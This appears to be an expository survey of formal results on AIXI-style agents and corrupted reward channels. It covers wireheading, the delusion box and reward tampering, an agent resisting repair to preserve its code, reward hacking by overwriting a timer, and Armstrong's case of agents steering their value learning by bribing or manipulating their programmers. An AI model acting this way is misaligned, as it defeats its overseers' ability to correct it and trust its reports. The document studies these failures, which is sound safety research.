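# Formal results on universal-prior value learners and corrupted reward channels

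## Agents, rewards and the universal prior

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and its task is to maximize the total. The designers choose the reward to represent something they want, such as a clean house or a win in a race. The reward reaches the agent through a reward channel, which consists of the sensors, software and human evaluators that produce it. Any part of that channel can fail. Some theorists study how an ideal agent with unlimited computing power should act when its rewards may be false, and under what conditions it could find out that they are.

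*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward, which the designers want maximised, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Reward corruption is a systematic difference between the two. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot steps into the shower and water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading for as long as the robot stands there. Such corruption is worse than noise because it does not average out over many readings.

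An agent that maximises the reading will stay in the shower. If an agent's design allows for the reading being wrong, it is still not clear that the agent should leave, because a broken sensor and a truly valuable shower produce the same data.

### Actions, histories and policies

An agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₜ. The history h is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π assigns an action to every possible history, or a probability to each action if the agent randomises. It therefore specifies in advance all of the agent's behaviour, including how it learns. An environment ν gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

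Much of reinforcement learning works with a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the world is always in one of a set of states. For the robot, "in the shower" and "in the kitchen" could be two states. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

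A reward function scores one state at a time, while a utility function, as this literature uses the term, scores a whole history. The sum of the rewards in the history is one possible utility function. Another might count the cakes that appear in the camera images and ignore the reward sensor.

### The universal prior and AIXI's rule

An agent that does not know its environment can start from a list of candidates and give each one a weight w(ν), its prior probability. The weighted average of their predictions is a Bayesian mixture, written ξ:

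ξ(observations and rewards | actions) = Σ{ν} w(ν) · ν(observations and rewards | actions)

After a history h, each candidate's weight changes to its posterior, w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that the candidate and the mixture gave to what the agent received. A candidate gains weight if it gave this a higher probability than the mixture did, and its weight drops to zero if it ruled this out. Two candidates that give the same probability to everything the agent sees always keep the same ratio of weights, which causes much of the trouble with corrupted rewards.

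This leaves open which candidates to include and how to weight them. In work on pure prediction published in 1964, Ray Solomonoff included every hypothesis that a computer program can express and weighted each by roughly 2 to the minus program length. This is the universal prior. A 30-bit program starts with 1,024 times less weight than a 20-bit one. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits the inclusion of every hypothesis to Epicurus, who advised keeping all those that fit the facts, and the weighting to Ockham, who preferred the simplest. Program length depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine U that runs the programs.

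Marcus Hutter joined this prior to a planning procedure and called the result AIXI. The main step, as Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it, is to take the standard equations for acting well in a known environment and put the universal mixture where the known environment used to be. For an agent that lives m steps, the action at step k is

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

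W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q, and W is the combined weight of all programs that print exactly the given observations and rewards when fed the actions a₁ to aₘ. Some of those observations and rewards have already occurred, so a program that would have printed a different past adds nothing to W. AIXI learns only by eliminating such programs. The first line is easiest to read from right to left. The total reward of each possible future is multiplied by that future's weight. The calculation then sums over the last observation and reward, picks the best last action, and repeats these two operations one step earlier each time until it reaches the present. "Arg max" returns the action with the highest score instead of the score itself.

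Suppose the robot has one step left and only two programs remain. A 20-bit program prints a reading of 1 for the shower, and a 23-bit program prints 0. Both print 0.6 for baking a cake. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the expected reading in the shower is 8/9, or about 0.89, and AIXI chooses the shower over the cake. The r in the rule always means observed reward, and no symbol stands for true reward. This is why theorists expect such an agent to take control of its own reward channel if it can, which they call wireheading.

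### What AIXI's optimality means

AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report). Another agent may do better in any single environment.

No agent can do best in every environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment where the first action determines all rewards. Action α brings a reward of 1 for ever, and action β brings a reward of 0 for ever. Swapping the two labels gives another computable environment. The agent must choose before it has any evidence about which of the two it is in, so every deterministic policy gets a reward of 0 for ever in one of them.

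The guarantee also depends on the prior. Hutter's 2003 paper calls the theory parameter-free. This is nearly right for prediction, since changing the universal machine alters the number of mistakes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that nothing similar holds for action. Their main construction takes any computable policy π and builds an environment that behaves identically to the original mixture while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. In the new prior, they give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2.

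With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from π then has an expected value below ε, so AIXI follows π as long as π's expected value exceeds ε. Experience cannot correct this, because the punishing environment and the original mixture assign the same probabilities to everything the agent sees while it follows π. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can limit AIXI to predicting one bit in three correctly, whereas random guessing would average half.

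The best defence of AIXI is that these machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter call them. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, and Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. A claim about AIXI's behaviour is therefore reliable only if it holds whichever machine is used to define the prior.

A stronger standard requires the gap between an agent's expected future reward and the best achievable one to eventually shrink to some small ε in every environment of the class. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, meets this standard for any ε below 1/4. The paper proposes an agent that does meet it, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its own future returns. The agent takes a random action at a small fixed rate, so it keeps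 testing options that a pure maximiser would drop.

AIXI is also uncomputable, because finding W exactly requires knowing what every program will print, and no procedure can determine that in general. In a 2012 article, Hutter called AIXI limit-computable, which means that some program could output a series of guesses at each action that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter first defined it, is not even limit-computable. One obstacle is that the choice between two actions can depend on whether their values are exactly equal. The other is that the original definition of value conditions on the agent surviving for ever. An agent that uses a different definition of value and only has to come within ε of the best value is limit-computable.

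Nobody can build AIXI, but it is still useful for studying reward corruption. If AIXI controlled a robot and kept it in the shower because water short-circuited the reward sensor and produced high readings, a lack of computing power could not explain the failure.

### Regret

To say how badly an agent does, theorists use regret. Everitt and colleagues define it as the true reward that the best policy for the actual environment μ would collect by time t, minus the true reward that the agent's policy π collects:

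Reg(μ, π, t) = max{π′} G(μ, π′, t) − G(μ, π, t)

G is the expected total true reward from a given starting state. The baseline for regret is a policy chosen with full knowledge of μ, so a learner nearly always has some regret, and the size of that regret is what matters.

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so a single measure of regret must combine its regrets across the possible environments. Worst-case regret over a class is the policy's largest regret in any environment in the class. Expected regret, or Bayes regret, is the average under a prior. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that minimising Bayes regret is the same as maximising expected payoff, because the best achievable payoff in each environment does not depend on the agent's policy and so its average is a constant. AIXI therefore minimises expected regret under its own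 prior, with regret measured in observed reward.

The best behaviour under one measure can differ from the best under the other. Suppose the robot lives for ten steps and spends each one either in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or baking a cake, where it reads 0.6. In one environment, a short circuit causes the shower reading, and the true reward there is 0. In the other, the shower reading is correct, say because the household badly wants the shower scrubbed. The cake reading is correct in both. The best policy collects a true reward of 6 in the first environment, by baking throughout, and 10 in the second, by staying in the shower.

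| Policy | Regret if short circuit | Regret if reading is right | Worst case | Expected, 10% chance of short circuit | Expected, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shower | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Always bake | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Shower 4 steps, bake 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A robot whose prior puts the chance of a short circuit at 10% should stay in the shower, where its expected regret is only 0.6, although it will suffer the largest possible loss if the sensor is broken. To guard against the worst case, a robot should instead divide its time, which limits its regret to 2.4. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, because the readings are the same in both environments and the robot must therefore behave the same way in both.

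Under the prior in the 40% column, every policy has an expected regret of 2.4, which is also the lowest worst-case regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) proves the general result that, for a finite set of possibilities, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the lowest expected regret under the least favourable prior.

If the robot's sensor always reported the truth, and the robot were unsure only whether the shower is worth 0 or 1, it could step in once and check. If the reading is 0, it has lost 0.6, the value of one cake, and it bakes from then on. Its total regret never exceeds 0.6, however long it runs. With the corruptible sensor, the best worst-case regret is 0.24 per step, which comes to 2.4 after ten steps and 240 after a thousand. Total regret levels off when an agent has learned what it needs to know. With the corruptible sensor,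 it cannot level off in both environments, because no reading the robot can take distinguishes them.

Two lines of research follow from this. One replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, which the agent learns from evidence in some versions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) works out the mathematics for a broad class of utility functions and shows that some restriction is necessary. For example, if an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, with no penalty for waiting, it always gains by waiting one more step, so no best policy exists. In the other line, researchers keep the reward signal and ask whether any agent could learn the true reward from it. Everitt and colleagues study this by adding to the MDP a function that turns true rewards into observed ones.

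## Maximising observed reward versus maximising a utility function

AIXI maximises observed reward, so it has an incentive to tamper with its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out which of several AIXI-like agents would tamper if they were able to.

### The delusion box

Their delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts: an ordinary action and a program d for the box. The environment returns an observation o in response to the ordinary action, and the agent receives d(o). At the start, d passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any control an agent has over its own inputs, such as a house robot's ability to short-circuit its reward sensor at will.

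For a reward maximiser, the choice of program is easy. It replaces the reward with 1, the highest possible value, and leaves the rest of the observation alone. Whether the agent does this depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let p be that probability, and let r̄ be the reward per step that the agent expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Then:

value of using the box ≥ p · 1

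value of not using the box ≤ p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1

The first line assumes that reaching for a missing box earns nothing. The second assumes that every environment without a box pays the full reward of 1. Both assumptions count against the box, yet using it still has the higher value once p > 1 − p(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work pays 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. These thresholds are upper limits. For instance, if environments without a box also paid only 0.5, the agent would start using the box at p = 0.5.

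The derivation works only if p gets this high. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough for that to happen, but AIXI is not guaranteed to. Under Leike and Hutter's contrived prior, AIXI might never try the box. The result therefore applies to reward maximisers that have found out what the box does. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and their reasoning "arguments" because much of their work falls short of theorem and proof.

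An agent without a reward signal can still use the box to fake its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and every step of delay halves the value. Suppose three observations would satisfy the goal, and achieving it without the box takes ten steps. Faking the observations is worth at least p · 2⁻³, and achieving the goal without the box is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

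Their prediction-seeking agent receives a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to print something predictable, because it would make mistakes predicting the real environment. Both of these agents have to overwrite their observations, so they stop receiving information about the real environment, whereas the reward maximiser can forge its reward and still observe the environment.

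The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It learns nothing about what lies behind the box from output it programmed itself, so it will not use the box consistently. The argument strictly covers only a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. People usually build machines to do something other than learn, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised and that it could still take harmful actions to achieve its goal.

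Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can alter the agent's code. In their simplest case, the only possible alteration turns the agent into a program that sets the box to output a reward of 0. A reward maximiser with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original code survives. Its best policy matches that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, so a robot in this position would have a reason to stop anyone from repairing it.

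### Whether trained systems pursue reward

These arguments apply to agents that plan to maximise reward, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued since 2022 that trained systems do not optimise reward. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises Turner's view as the claim that reward "carves grooves" into an agent's dispositions.

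In the training methods Turner has in mind, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. The network itself does not compare options by their reward. Suppose designers press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the press strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. The trained robot may know that the button produces reward and still have no tendency to press it. It may even have a reason to avoid pressing it, since doing so would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would then reach the bin.

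Training that selects for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. It selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanied the reward, such as rubbish being in bins. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

None of this contradicts Ring and Orseau. Their reward maximiser has predicted reward written into its action rule, as AIXI does. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward channel, but denies that AIXI shows where the training of real networks leads. The delusion-box argument applies to a system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, not to a network that merely acts on habits that reward once strengthened.

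Turner has since dropped one supporting argument, that a system early in training has no concept of reward and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it unprompted. Turner proposes testing whether a system reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

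By this standard, a model that hard-codes the answers to a set of software tests is exploiting a badly specified task, which does not show that it values the reward signal. A commenter on Turner's later post, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, raised a harder case, in which an AI told to minimise a computation's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. The AI tampered with the measurement itself, but this still does not show why it did so.

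Other positions fall in between. *Two Notions of a Goal* accepts that agents do not usually learn to pursue reward as such, but treats reward as a measure of success that they optimise. It argues that without such a measure, it is hard to explain how an agent that keeps learning balances exploring against using what it knows. In slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx suggests that reward signals are evidence about some more basic value, which the agent represents and pursues.

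### Utility functions of the whole history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, started from the premise that Turner rejects: in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. If that is so, a different goal requires a different kind of agent. The simplest candidate is the observation-utility maximiser. It has a fixed utility function U over complete histories, and it acts by the rule

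aₖ = arg max{a} Σ{h} U(h) · P(h | past, a)

Here h runs over the complete histories that could follow from what has happened so far, and P is the agent's probability of each one if it takes action a now and carries out its plans afterwards. AIXI is the special case in which U is the sum of the rewards.

Such an agent could, it seems, make life easy for itself by rewriting U so that everything scores a million. The argument that it would not do so has three premises:

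1. The agent scores every option, including the option of rewriting U, with the U that it has now.
2. It correctly predicts that after the rewrite it would choose its actions by the new function.
3. U gives no credit for the rewrite itself, and nobody else rewards or punishes the agent for it.

An agent that maximises a utility function U gains nothing by replacing U with another function, and will usually lose something, because actions chosen to score well under the other function cannot be expected to score better under U than actions chosen for U. For example, a robot that values cakes can foresee that if it changed its utility function to score every outcome at a million, it would have no reason to bake. Its current function gives that future a low score because there would be few cakes.

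*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proves a version of this by contradiction. If an agent could do strictly better by switching to another policy, that policy would have to do strictly better than the agent's own after at least one possible next observation. But the agent's own policy already picks the best option available at that point, including the best policy to switch to. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, and an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program. Without the last assumption, an agent can have a good reason to change its utility function. For example, a neighbour might inspect the robot's code and offer a thousand cakes to any robot that values tidiness instead.

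A similar argument applies to memory. U is defined on the history that took place, not the agent's record of it. Writing a thousand imaginary cakes into the record adds no cakes to the history, and it leaves the agent to make later decisions using false information. A physical machine needs more careful design, because it can only calculate U from what is in its memory. Its planner must evaluate possible futures using its present record and predictions. If the planner instead maximises the number its utility calculation will produce tomorrow, a plan to forge the record would score highly.

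### When the utility function reads the sensors

A fixed utility function does not necessarily stop an agent from tampering with its sensors. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed utility function and no reward signal, but it still uses the delusion box because its utility depends only on what its sensors output. For example, if a robot's utility function counts the cakes in its camera images, taping a photograph of cakes over the lens is an efficient way to maximise it.

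U can do better than this because the history also contains the agent's actions. It can give a low score to a history in which the robot tapes a photograph over the lens and then sees cakes. But someone has to build that judgement into U, and it has to cover every way of spoiling a camera. The general form is

U(h) = Σ{s} P(s | h) · v(s)

where v(s) is the value of a state of the world s, such as a kitchen with one cake in it, and P(s | h) is the probability of that state given everything the agent has done and seen. The sensor premise holds only if this inference is correct.

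Suppose a state with a cake has a value of 1 and a state without one has a value of 0. Baking succeeds 80% of the time, and the camera shows truthfully whether it has, so the expected utility of baking is 0.8. Taping up the photograph guarantees an image of a cake, so its utility is the probability U assigns to a real cake given that action and image. If the inference inside U is sound, this is the chance that there was already a cake in the kitchen, say 5%, and the robot bakes. If the inference does not account for the tape and treats the image as 95% reliable, the robot tapes up the photograph. The robot's predictions about the world can be perfectly accurate in both cases.

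If the agent uses the same probabilities for planning and for the inference inside U, the problem disappears from its own point of view. The expected utility of a plan is then

Σ{h} P(h | plan) Σ{s} P(s | h) · v(s) = Σ{s} P(s | plan) · v(s)

The observations drop out of the right-hand side, so the plan scores well only if the agent expects it to produce good states. Observations still matter indirectly, because an agent that can see the kitchen can choose better actions later. The remaining risk is that the shared probabilities are wrong or that v is wrong.

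### Utility defined on a learned model

Designers can write v by hand if they also write the agent's model of the world, as they can for chess. Writing v is harder when the agent has to learn its model, because the states that v should refer to do not exist yet when the designers write v. In Hibbard's solution, the agent first goes through a training phase, in which it searches for the program that best explains its history, judged by both fit and prior probability. Then it matches a specification that the designers supplied in advance to some structure in that program, and calculates utility from that structure. One of Hibbard's specifications is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find structures in its model that correspond to John Smith and to health.

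Hibbard supports the approach with two small examples. In the simpler one, the world contains a hidden switch that is on or off, and a coin toss sets its position every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if its previous action correctly predicted the switch. The agent observes the switch through a sensor, which it can override to display anything.

If the agent leaves the sensor alone, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. If it overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the utility function instead compared the prediction with the display, the agent would override the sensor, because it could make the display match every time and score 1.

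In Hibbard's other example, the agent must match a variable that it never observes directly and has to infer from two others. It is right on 99% of steps when its sensors work and on 50% when they are overridden. In both examples, the agent benefits from accurate sensors because the world keeps changing in ways it cannot predict. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model would no longer need to observe anything, so Hibbard's argument against self-delusion would not apply, although the agent would have no particular reason to delude itself either. Hibbard answers in a later book that the real universe is not deterministic.

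The examples are not a general proof, as Hibbard acknowledges, and the approach will not work in every environment. The specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The model may also be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, remarks that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer has a more immediate problem than wireheading. That is true, but a less far-fetched case is an agent that models nearly everything well but misjudges one way of disturbing its own sensors. If that mistake made a useless action look valuable, a maximiser would favour the action.

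The 2015 book adds a further difficulty. A learned model is always an approximation, so the agent should keep improving it, and the agent's utility function changes along with the model. But the agent chooses its actions by its current utility function. It may calculate that disabling the updates would best serve that function, and its early errors would then become permanent.

### Utility functions that endorse delusion

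A utility function defined on states of the world can still favour tampering if the states include the condition of the sensors. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalise this by splitting a state s into an inner state š and a delusion d. The delusion is a function that maps the reward the agent should have received to the one it receives. The inner state covers the rest of the world, such as a chessboard or a kitchen. A utility function is inner-state-based if changing d never changes its value.

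For such a function, the agent's expected utility is

V(a) = Σ{š} B(š | a) · u(š)

where B(š | a) is the agent's probability of reaching inner state š after action a. The proof takes one line. The full sum runs over every combination of š and d, but u is the same for every d, so the probabilities of the different delusions simply add up. The agent has no incentive to delude itself, because delusion does not appear in what it maximises.

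The condition is necessary. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample is the utility function u(s) = d(u′(s)), where u′ is some ordinary measure of success, such as 1 for winning at chess. This is a function of the state of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but it measures the reward after the delusion d has acted on it. If the agent alters its sensor so that it always reports 1, then d returns 1 for any input. The agent knows that it has lost the game and that its sensor is broken, but its utility function still assigns a utility of 1 to that state.

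The distinction matters most when an agent has to learn its utility function from rewards. A utility function that equals observed reward is consistent with every reward the agent receives, whether or not someone has tampered with the channel, so no reward can be evidence against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior weight to do harm, but they do not prove it.

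Everitt and Hutter do show that a small dependence on d is tolerable. If changing d alters the utility by at most ε, an agent can gain at most ε by adding a delusion to a given inner state. One way to construct such functions is to write the state as a long string of bits, apply the same small scoring function to every short stretch of the string, and add up the results. A tampered sensor takes up only a few stretches, so it has little effect on the total. This works only if the string is laid out much like the world it represents and if people care about all parts of the world roughly equally. They leave open whether either condition is plausible.

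A more basic objection is that "observation-utility maximiser" describes every possible agent. Dewey gave the construction. Take any deterministic agent A and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises this U behaves exactly like A. An observation-utility maximiser can therefore sit in the shower for ever, or rewrite its own code on the fifth step because its U assigns 0 to any history in which it does not.

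Evaluating this U requires first working out what A would do, so U neither explains A's behaviour nor helps anyone design A. The construction still rules out any theorem that all observation-utility maximisers leave their sensors and code alone. The third premise of the argument against rewriting U, that U assigns no value to the rewrite itself, is false for some utility functions, so any protection has to come from the content of U.

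### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Dewey's rule scores histories of a fixed length. Wyeth and Hutter set out to solve a problem that arises when the rule is extended to an agent with an unlimited future and a universal prior. A universal prior includes programs that print a few observations and then run for ever without printing another, and no algorithm can identify and remove these programs. As a result, the agent's mixture may give a history a higher probability than all of its possible continuations combined, such as 0.5 for the history and 0.4 for the continuations. If U is defined only on infinite histories, it assigns no value to the missing 0.1.

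One solution is to treat the missing probability as a chance of death, so that the interaction ends here with probability 0.1. The designers must then also assign utilities to finite histories, and the agent can calculate an ordinary expected value. For AIXI, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 from then on.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the environment permanently stops producing output before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3, because each reward of 2 is also multiplied by the chance of surviving to receive it. An agent that interprets the end of output as death therefore chooses action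 1.

That conclusion depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Death counts as 0, so it is the worst outcome if rewards are positive and the best if they are all negative. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work in which agents with negative rewards behave suicidally. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches any real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just be a poor predictor.

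Their alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent then has a whole set of them, containing every way of sharing out the missing 0.1 among the possible continuations. Mathematicians call this an imprecise probability. To get a single value from the set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for utilities of at least 0 is

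∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, over all b from 0 upwards

For each level b, the mixture guarantees a probability of ν(u ≥ b) to histories with a utility of at least b. Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation has at least that utility. The result equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it plans for the worst-case distribution.

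If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever. The Choquet integral then gives the same value as the death reading, and the standard AIXI value is a special case. In the perilous environment, however, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that always taking action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Its value is 4/3, because the interaction ends after t steps with probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ and such a history is worth at least 2 − 2⁻ᵗ. Action 2 is now better than action 1, although the environment is the same.

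If u is continuous, meaning that a long enough stretch of history fixes its value as closely as one likes, then an optimal policy exists under either reading. The imprecise reading has one mathematical advantage, which is that if programs can also approximate u and the mixture from below, then a program can approximate the agent's Choquet value from below. Under the death reading, such a program may not exist when some rewards are negative. The advantage is modest, since existing methods of approximating AIXI do not need to approximate the value from below.

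Treating the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether there is a better justification for some version of Solomonoff's older remedy, which was to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Their results give observation-utility maximisers a rigorous mathematical basis, but they require only that u be continuous. Both a discounted count of the cakes in camera images and AIXI's discounted sum of rewards meet this condition. Whether the agent tampers with its inputs therefore still depends on the u that its designers write down, and Dewey proposed that they should not have to write it down.

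## Learning a utility function, and steering what is learned

Dewey's alternative, the value learner, has a set of candidate utility functions and weights each one by the evidence in its history. A house robot might have one candidate that counts cakes and another that measures tidiness, and it would shift weight between them as it hears from the household. But what the household tells the robot depends partly on what the robot does, so the robot may be able to steer its learning towards whichever candidate is easier to satisfy.

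### The value learner's rule

An observation-utility maximiser scores each possible history h with one function. A value learner scores it with a weighted average of many:

aₖ = arg max{a} Σ{h} P₁(h | past, a) Σ{U} U(h) · P₂(U | h)

P₁ is the same distribution over complete histories as P in the observation-utility maximiser's rule. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h.

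The designers can leave most of P₁ to a universal prior and to experience, but they have to supply the candidate utility functions and P₂, both defined for every complete history. *Learning What to Value* describes this as giving the agent an idea of what counts as evidence about the utility function. When P₁ is wrong, the agent sees something it did not expect, but no observation can show that P₂ is wrong, because the agent never observes a utility.

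The weights depend on the future history h rather than on the agent's present beliefs. *Value learners & wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's model, explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and does not know whether its owner is at home or at work. One candidate utility function rewards delivery to the home and the other rewards delivery to the workplace. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the owner is lowers utility by 0.1. A value learner expects a utility of 0.9 from finding out first, because it will then deliver to the right place, and 0.5 from guessing. If the drone scored its future deliveries by its present 50–50 weights, a delivery to either place would be worth 0.5, and finding out would only lower utility by 0.1.

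The inner sum in Dewey's formula depends on nothing but h, so it defines a single function:

Ū(h) = Σ{U} U(h) · P₂(U | h)

A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with the utility function Ū. Forging its memory would not change Ū, but the agent can choose actions that lead to histories in which P₂ assigns high probability to a convenient candidate.

The formula also requires the agent to plan to the end of the interaction, which no real machine can do. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead may work against its own later decisions. In a discussion of the commentary, someone compares such an agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due after that. In two years the hedonist will start to worry about repaying the loan, so the best plan today includes a way to prevent that worry.

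### When an agent can shift its own beliefs

Dewey argued that an agent whose beliefs obey the axioms of probability cannot purposefully make any utility function more probable. Similarly, reading a thermometer may raise or lower someone's estimate of the temperature, but if they expect the reading to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it before looking.

To see what the argument needs, take one distribution P that covers both histories and utility functions, and derive P₁ and P₂ from it. The probability that the agent expects to give U later, if it takes action a, is

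Σ{h} P(h | past, a) · P(U | h) = Σ{h} P(h and U | past, a) = P(U | past, a)

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up all the histories. If the agent's actions have no effect on which utility function is correct, and the choice of action is not itself evidence about it, then

P(U | past, a) = P(U | past)

The expected later belief then equals the present belief, whatever the agent does. This equation is an assumption about how the correct utility function relates to the agent's actions, and it does not follow from the axioms.

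Designers who specify P₁ and P₂ separately can easily violate it. Any P₁ and P₂ multiply together into a valid distribution for each action, so the first line always holds, but P(U | past, a) can still differ between actions. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post on the AI alignment forums, gives the example of a coin that lands out of sight on a rock. The agent's utility function depends on which side is up when the agent last looks. The agent starts at 50–50 and updates on what it sees, which looks like ordinary learning. But if it can turn the coin over, it can raise the later probability of heads to 1.

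If the designers instead make the utility function depend on how the coin originally landed, and give the agent one distribution that includes this fact, then turning the coin to heads gives the agent no evidence that it landed heads. The agent can still learn by looking, but its expected later belief stays at 0.5. Dewey's claim is correct for this second agent and false for the first, although both have coherent probabilities.

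### Motivated value selection

An agent has a reason to steer its beliefs about its utility function whenever one candidate function is easier to satisfy than another. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a thought experiment called "Cake or Death". An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one unit of utility under the corresponding function. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it has worked out that they will answer "cake".

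If the agent asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it does not ask, its weights stay at 50–50 and killing three people scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it does not ask and kills them. The agent follows Dewey's rule exactly, so it is not repeating the drone's mistake of scoring future deliveries by its present weights.

If the options were three cakes or one death, the same agent would have an incentive to ask, because hearing "cake" would raise its score from 1.5 to 3. It would even give up some of that gain to get the answer. Armstrong calls this behaviour motivated value selection and lists ways a capable agent might do it. It could question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, offer bribes, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

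The conservation condition rules out Cake or Death in this form. It requires that, for every utility function U and every action a,

E[later probability of U | a] = present probability of U

Here E is the agent's expectation. In the example, asking is certain to move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 1, which violates the condition. If the programmers were equally likely to give either answer, asking would still move the probability to 0 or 1, but the expected probability would stay at 0.5. Asking would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent would ask. The condition lets an agent learn but stops it from choosing the direction in which it learns. Armstrong calls it "conservation of expected ethics". The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had described a similar principle, Weak Desire Reflection, in 2008.

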